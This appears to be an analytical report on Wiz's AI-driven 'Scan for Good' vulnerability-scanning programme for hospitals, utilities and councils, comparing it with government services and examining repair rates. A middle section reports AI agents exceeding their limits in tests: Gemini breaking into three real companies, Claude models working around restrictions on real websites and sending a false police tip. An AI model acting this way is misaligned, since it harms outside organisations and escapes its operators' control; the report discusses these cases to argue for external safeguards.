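If the programme succeeds, Wiz will hold a list of serious weaknesses at hospitals, railways and town councils, including some that these organisations have not yet fixed. An attacker who stole the list would not need to search for targets.

*Trust and assurance at Pentest-Tools.com* warns that scan results and the data collected with them describe "how to attack a real system". Pentest-Tools.com, another scanning company, encrypts both, deletes reports automatically after 30 days and lets customers decide how long to keep the underlying results. Wiz may well have similar protections, but it does not appear to have published any for Scan for Good.

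Attackers already target technology companies that hold other people's secrets. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a post on Wiz's own blog, lists nine such companies that provide tools and computing for AI developers and disclosed security incidents in October. Updates in early November added three more. Wiz is not among them, and a security company probably protects itself better than most. But a list of open flaws at hospitals would also be worth more effort to steal. The bug bounty material that the Red Agent reached at Snowflake may have been a smaller list of the same kind.

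Private disclosure helps most here. It keeps the details from the public while the flaw is open, and if the owner acts quickly, the entry on the list soon loses its value to attackers. Snowflake repaired its workflow on the day it heard from Wiz. If a hospital had to wait months for a contractor, its entry would stay dangerous for much longer. Deleting the technical details after a repair would also help, although Wiz might want to keep some of them to check later whether the flaw has returned.

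### Gemini's break-ins during a test

On 18 September 2026, six days before the launch of Scan for Good, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three real companies. The break-ins happened in May, during a test run by Irregular, the security lab that also worked with Wiz on the ten practice websites.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the exercise asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company inside a closed test environment. The company shared its name with a real one, and the environment had an internet connection that Irregular had not intended. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found publicly exposed login details.

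Google says Gemini stopped in each case once it detected that it had reached a real company. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, told Reuters that Gemini had mistaken the three websites for part of the test, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Google reported no harm to the companies and did not consider the behaviour misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

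Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google publicly confirmed the incidents only after questions from The Wall Street Journal, though it had told the three companies and federal authorities. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty exercise. The comparison is weak because a bug bounty begins with an invitation from the owner, and neither Google nor Irregular has said that these companies gave one.

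The incident is mostly relevant to the permission rule. Permission only helps if the agent can tell which systems it covers, and names are often ambiguous. Many hospitals are called St Mary's, so an agent with permission to test one could find a password online that belongs to another. The safest remedy is to give the agent a fixed list of addresses and have separate software block everything else, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Wiz may already do this, but it does not appear to have described how it keeps the agents within scope.

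Scan for Good is safer than Irregular's test in some ways and riskier in others. The Red Agent's targets are real, so it has no reason to mistake a working hospital for part of a game. Its operators also expect it to be online and can plan for that. But Irregular's test should have been isolated from the internet, and the break-ins happened because of a gap in that isolation. A programme that tests live websites can't be isolated in this way, so it has to rely on limits on where the agent may go.

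Similar mistakes had already affected Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorised access. The incidents also involved Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online.

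Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. The commercial Red Agent scanned 350,000 assets on its busiest day. If it strayed once in every 47,000 assets, it would have done so about seven times that day. The real rate could be far lower, since a test run differs from a scan and the incidents depended on a faulty set-up. Still, even a very low error rate may be too high for a tool that works on this scale.

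### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic published a broader set of incidents on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, in tests and while Anthropic's staff were using it. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

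One of the incidents shows how an agent can disturb a public service without breaking into anything. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that in July a Claude model sent false information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

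These incidents challenge the minimal-proof rule more seriously than Gemini's break-ins do. Gemini stopped, although only after it had got in. Claude often treated a restriction as a problem to solve. The Red Agent needs some of the same persistence to be useful, as when it used an error message at Snowflake to get past a failed first attempt. An agent that responds to errors this way might also try to get past a rule that requires it to stop, unless something outside the model enforces the rule.

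Antipov similarly argues that Scan for Good's safety depends more on technical limits and human control than on the model's promises. Wiz's engineers have experience building such limits around an agent, and they presumably have more practice with live systems than the people who set up the failed tests. The Red Agent also has a narrower job than a general assistant, but it uses the same kinds of model, and its record of staying within bounds is not public.

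The police case also points to a gap in the disclosure rule, which covers flaws the agent finds. Wiz does not appear to have said what it will do if the agent itself makes a mistake. Irregular told the AI companies in late July about break-ins that had happened in May, and the police waited two months. A hospital would want to know the same day if an agent had changed a record or sent a message, because staff might already be acting on it. Before agreeing to a scan, the hospital could ask Wiz to promise same-day notice and to keep a log of the agent's actions that the hospital can inspect.

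## What does the programme add to existing help, and do the flaws get fixed?

Small public bodies could get free security checks before Scan for Good. In the United States, CISA offers vulnerability scanning to governments at every level and to public and private operators of critical infrastructure. Organisations sign up with their internet addresses, which CISA checks continuously, mainly for known flaws and for services that probably shouldn't be reachable from the internet. It sends them a weekly report.

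CISA's scanner looks for known flaws. It might well have flagged the rail operator's database, if the operator had registered the right address. It would have been much less likely to detect that strangers could send commands to the public hospital's alert channel.

Britain's NCSC runs a free service called Early Warning. British organisations register their IP addresses and domain names, and the agency alerts them when information from outside sources suggests a break-in or a vulnerable service. Early Warning does no scanning of its own. The NCSC also used to run Web Check, which was closer to Scan for Good and looked for common mistakes on public websites. In 2025 the agency announced that it would retire Web Check by the end of March 2026, and pointed users towards commercial products.

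Some companies also offer free help. Invicti (2026) announced in August that qualifying US water utilities could use its scanning platform free for three months, with an engineer to help them set up the tests and interpret the results. Microsoft started a programme for rural American hospitals in 2024, with free security assessments, training and discounts on its products.

| Service | Who qualifies | What it tests | How deeply | Who helps with repairs |
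|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for Good | Accepted infrastructure operators, public services, healthcare bodies and nonprofits | Public websites, APIs and applications | AI agents look for combinations of weaknesses, and researchers confirm them | Wiz, in the published cases |
| CISA vulnerability scanning | US governments and critical infrastructure operators | Registered internet addresses | Repeated automatic checks, mainly for known flaws | Mostly the organisation itself, using advice in the report |
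| NCSC Early Warning | UK organisations | Nothing directly | Alerts based on other people's information | The organisation itself |
| Invicti's offer | Qualifying US water utilities | Web applications and APIs | Scans that check whether a flaw is exploitable | An engineer advises, and the utility makes the changes |
| Microsoft's programme | Rural US hospitals | The hospital's general security | An assessment, not an attempted break-in | The hospital, with training and discounts |

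Scan for Good seems to offer deeper testing than the two public services, and more help afterwards. But CISA keeps checking, which Wiz hasn't promised to do. An American hospital would probably do best to sign up for both.

What CISA offers may change soon. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, the agency lost about a third of its workforce, has since added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* reports that on 26 October CISA gave itself 60 days to review its existing services, so the review should end around Christmas.

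### Why the human help matters

In October, Anthropic launched a free AI scanner for open-source software that takes almost the opposite approach to Wiz's. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains that the scanner sends findings straight to a project's developers without human review, because that review had become a bottleneck in Anthropic's research.

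The scanner's reports seem to be good. Penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged 85 fit to report under Anthropic's disclosure rules, 11 genuine but duplicates, and one invalid. The older agents in the university test did far worse, although they were probing a live network, while the scanner reads source code.

Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with serious reports and have time to investigate more. A rural hospital with one IT person has far less capacity than that, so Wiz has good reason to keep its human checks.

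### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, cited an order of 2 June 2026 in support of the programme. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance through CISA. One purpose was to "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for state and local authorities and for infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities".

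Where appropriate, those tools include "covered frontier models", which are advanced AI models that the director of the National Security Agency designates based on classified tests of their cyber abilities.

Scan for Good fits this aim closely, since it brings advanced AI tools to rural hospitals and similar organisations. But the order doesn't set up a scanning service or give anyone an enforceable right to one, and agencies can only carry it out with money that Congress has already approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that this left it unclear who would pay for the expanded services to states and local authorities. CISA therefore has a practical reason to welcome a company that does some of the work for free, whatever its quality.

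California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program on 10 August to help find vulnerabilities in state systems and critical infrastructure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

### Gold Eagle

The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry. It is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings, and help distribute patches (software updates that fix flaws).

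The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, and White House (2026) claimed it was already taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, as The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports. It mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

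A month later, CISA and the Treasury released software to handle the reports. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), the software helps to weed out duplicates and check that each report is valid. If a report meets CISA's requirements, the software then opens a case on VINCE, the agency's existing platform for coordinating disclosure.

That system suits some of Wiz's findings much better than others. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* covers new flaws in products and services, including medical devices and industrial equipment, and CISA works on them with the supplier. The flaw in the shared hospital software fits this process well, but the national archive's key fits poorly because there is no supplier for CISA to work with. Most of the five public-interest cases look more like the archive's, though the alert channel or the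 booking site may be a product that other hospitals have bought.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared information could be especially valuable to municipalities and other small operators. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, was more worried that companies may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix yet, because it is unclear how far the law would protect them.

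No published source appears to link Gold Eagle to Scan for Good. The closest connection is that Andersen's statement cites the order that created the clearinghouse. The White House described Gold Eagle again in a late-November summary of its cyber plans. EdexLive's report on that summary, *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, doesn't mention Wiz's programme. The omission is only weak evidence that the two are separate, because the summary covered many programmes briefly and Google could be sharing findings privately.

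A link would make sense because the order calls for the clearinghouse to "deconflict" scanning, meaning to keep scanners from interfering with each other. If Wiz and CISA both probe the same hospital in the same week, its IT manager may struggle to tell their scans from a criminal's.

### From a report to a repair

Suppose Wiz finds that a small hospital's booking site, which a contractor built six years ago, is leaking the password to its appointments database.

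To get a flaw fixed, Wiz first has to reach someone who can act on it. A hospital that applied to the programme has presumably given a name and a phone number. If Wiz tested the site under a disclosure policy, it may have only a shared email address that nobody reads at weekends. An unexpected message about a security emergency also looks like a scam, and a receptionist who deletes it may be following the hospital's training.

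Wiz has already confirmed the flaw, but the hospital still has to work out which of its systems contains it and who is responsible for that system. The PHP flaws that Wiz announced in October showed how hard this can be. CISA advised organisations to list every system that used PHP and warned that PHP is often hidden inside other software, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. In MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, Travis Rosiek of the security company Rubrik says organisations need to be clear about who is responsible for patching each system. This could take our hospital weeks if its contract with the site's builder has run out.

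Then somebody has to change the system, which sometimes means correcting one setting. But Ramy Rahman of ArmorCode, another security company, told ITPro that many organisations probably run versions of PHP so old that they no longer get updates. Those organisations may also have to upgrade the applications built on PHP, or wait for a supplier. CISA advised anyone who couldn't patch PHP straight away to take the affected systems offline. At a hospital, that would stop patients from booking, and a contractor shouldn't make that decision alone.

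Once the leak is closed, the hospital can replace the password. If it does this too early, the new password may leak as well. Every program that used the old password needs the new one. If nobody kept a list of those programs, the nightly backup might stop working without anyone noticing. Fear of breaking something this way can lead staff to put off the change. The hospital may also need to end active login sessions, as at the rail operator, since a new password doesn't necessarily cancel them.

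None of this removes an intruder who is already inside. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that in a recent attack on Ivanti's remote-access devices, the attackers' activity escaped Ivanti's own checking tool, so a clean result didn't rule out a break-in. The security company Rapid7 advised customers to save the device's memory and logs, if possible, before restarting it. A worried IT manager might well restart the server first and destroy some of the evidence. The hospital may also have kept its logs for only a few days, and might then never be able to tell patients whether a stranger copied their records.

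Finally, someone should repeat the original test from outside. The contractor may have fixed a test copy of the site and forgotten the live one, or closed one route to the database and left another open. An AI agent could probably repeat the test very cheaply. Wiz does not appear to have said whether the programme includes a retest.

### How long repairs take

Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, and the median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43. These are the best current figures, and they come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which GitLab cites in a post that also promotes its own security tools.

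The two figures are worse together than either is alone, because organisations fixed fewer than half of the flaws, and the 43 days presumably covers only the ones they fixed. The rest were still at least partly open.

Attackers move much faster. Cloudflare's chief executive said on X that the company, which carries a large share of web traffic, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours of it. But two days after the patch came out, the security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful attacks, partly because each attack has to suit its target's version and set-up.

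The US government now requires its own agencies to fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days. The rule doesn't cover private hospitals or town councils, and a deadline alone wouldn't give them anyone to do the work.

Verizon's figures cover known vulnerabilities, most of which need a patch. They may be a poor guide to the leaked keys and missing checks in Wiz's cases, which often need no patch. Snowflake's same-day repair is also not much of a guide to how quickly a municipality would fix a flaw, because Snowflake is a large technology company with a security team.

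Luttwak and Nagli report hundreds of fixes but not how many findings are still open or how long the repairs took. If organisations in the programme fixed only 26% of what Wiz reported, 300 repairs would leave about 850 weaknesses open. The share fixed is very likely higher, because Wiz tells each organisation directly and helps with the work. Wiz could fill both gaps without identifying anybody by publishing how many weaknesses it reported, how many were fixed, and the median time from report to repair.

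The programme helps organisations decide what to fix first, which is a common bottleneck. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August because AI is now finding vulnerabilities so quickly. A small hospital can more easily act on one confirmed finding, with a person to phone about it, than on a list of 400 possible problems.

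### What Wiz and Google get out of it

Wiz gets publicity from the programme. The trade press ran a story about AI protecting hospitals and railways on the day of the launch, and that story also advertises the commercial Red Agent. Google benefits too, because Scan for Good shows Gemini and Wiz working together, a combination that *Google Cloud sets out AI security plan with Gemini & Wiz* (Tarre, 2026) describes as central to Google Cloud's security strategy.

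Some participants might become customers. Wiz separately advertises a free vulnerability scan for businesses, which begins with a call with one of its experts and a connection to the business's cloud accounts. Companies commonly find buyers this way, and Scan for Good could similarly help Wiz sell to a large hospital group or a national railway. It is a less plausible way to sell to small charities. Wiz's page for the business scan lists customers including Morgan Stanley, BMW and LVMH, and a village clinic could probably never afford what they buy. Impressing companies like these may be worth more to Wiz than signing up the clinics.

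The programme also gives Wiz experience with the old, home-made and neglected systems that hospitals and town councils run, which may be less common among its usual customers. If engineers study why the Red Agent failed on an unusual booking site, it could do better on the next one. Wiz does not appear to have said whether it uses findings from the programme to improve the agent, or whether Google may use them to train models. Participants have good reason to ask, particularly if the scan touches patient data.

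Some people will object that free help makes an organisation dependent on the vendor. A scan might find three problems with a hospital's website, which Wiz then helps to fix. Six months later the website has changed, nobody at the hospital has learned how to check it, and the only people who know where it tends to go wrong sell a product for checking it. The problem is easy to see in Invicti's offer, because a water utility that has come to rely on the platform must pay or do without it in the fourth month.

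The repairs already made seem useful whatever the motive. The archive's 8.8 million files are safer now that the exposed key can do less, and that would be true even if Wiz had acted purely to impress Morgan Stanley. The worry about next year's flaws remains.

Still, the risk of dependence looks fairly small for a scan from outside. The hospital doesn't have to install anything or move its data, so it can leave at any time. It would be more tied to Wiz if it connected its cloud accounts. American organisations can also fall back on CISA's free scanning, which is shallower but continues at least until CISA finishes its review. Wiz could reduce the risk further by giving each organisation a plain written account of what went wrong, how the repair works and how to retest it, so any contractor could take over.

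### Since the launch

Since September, Wiz and Google seem to have published only one new result from the programme, the flaw in shared hospital software that Google announced in October. They do not appear to have announced any new partners, an updated count of repairs, or the global expansion that Popa promised.

It has been only ten weeks, and Wiz Research spent part of that time on the PHP flaws.
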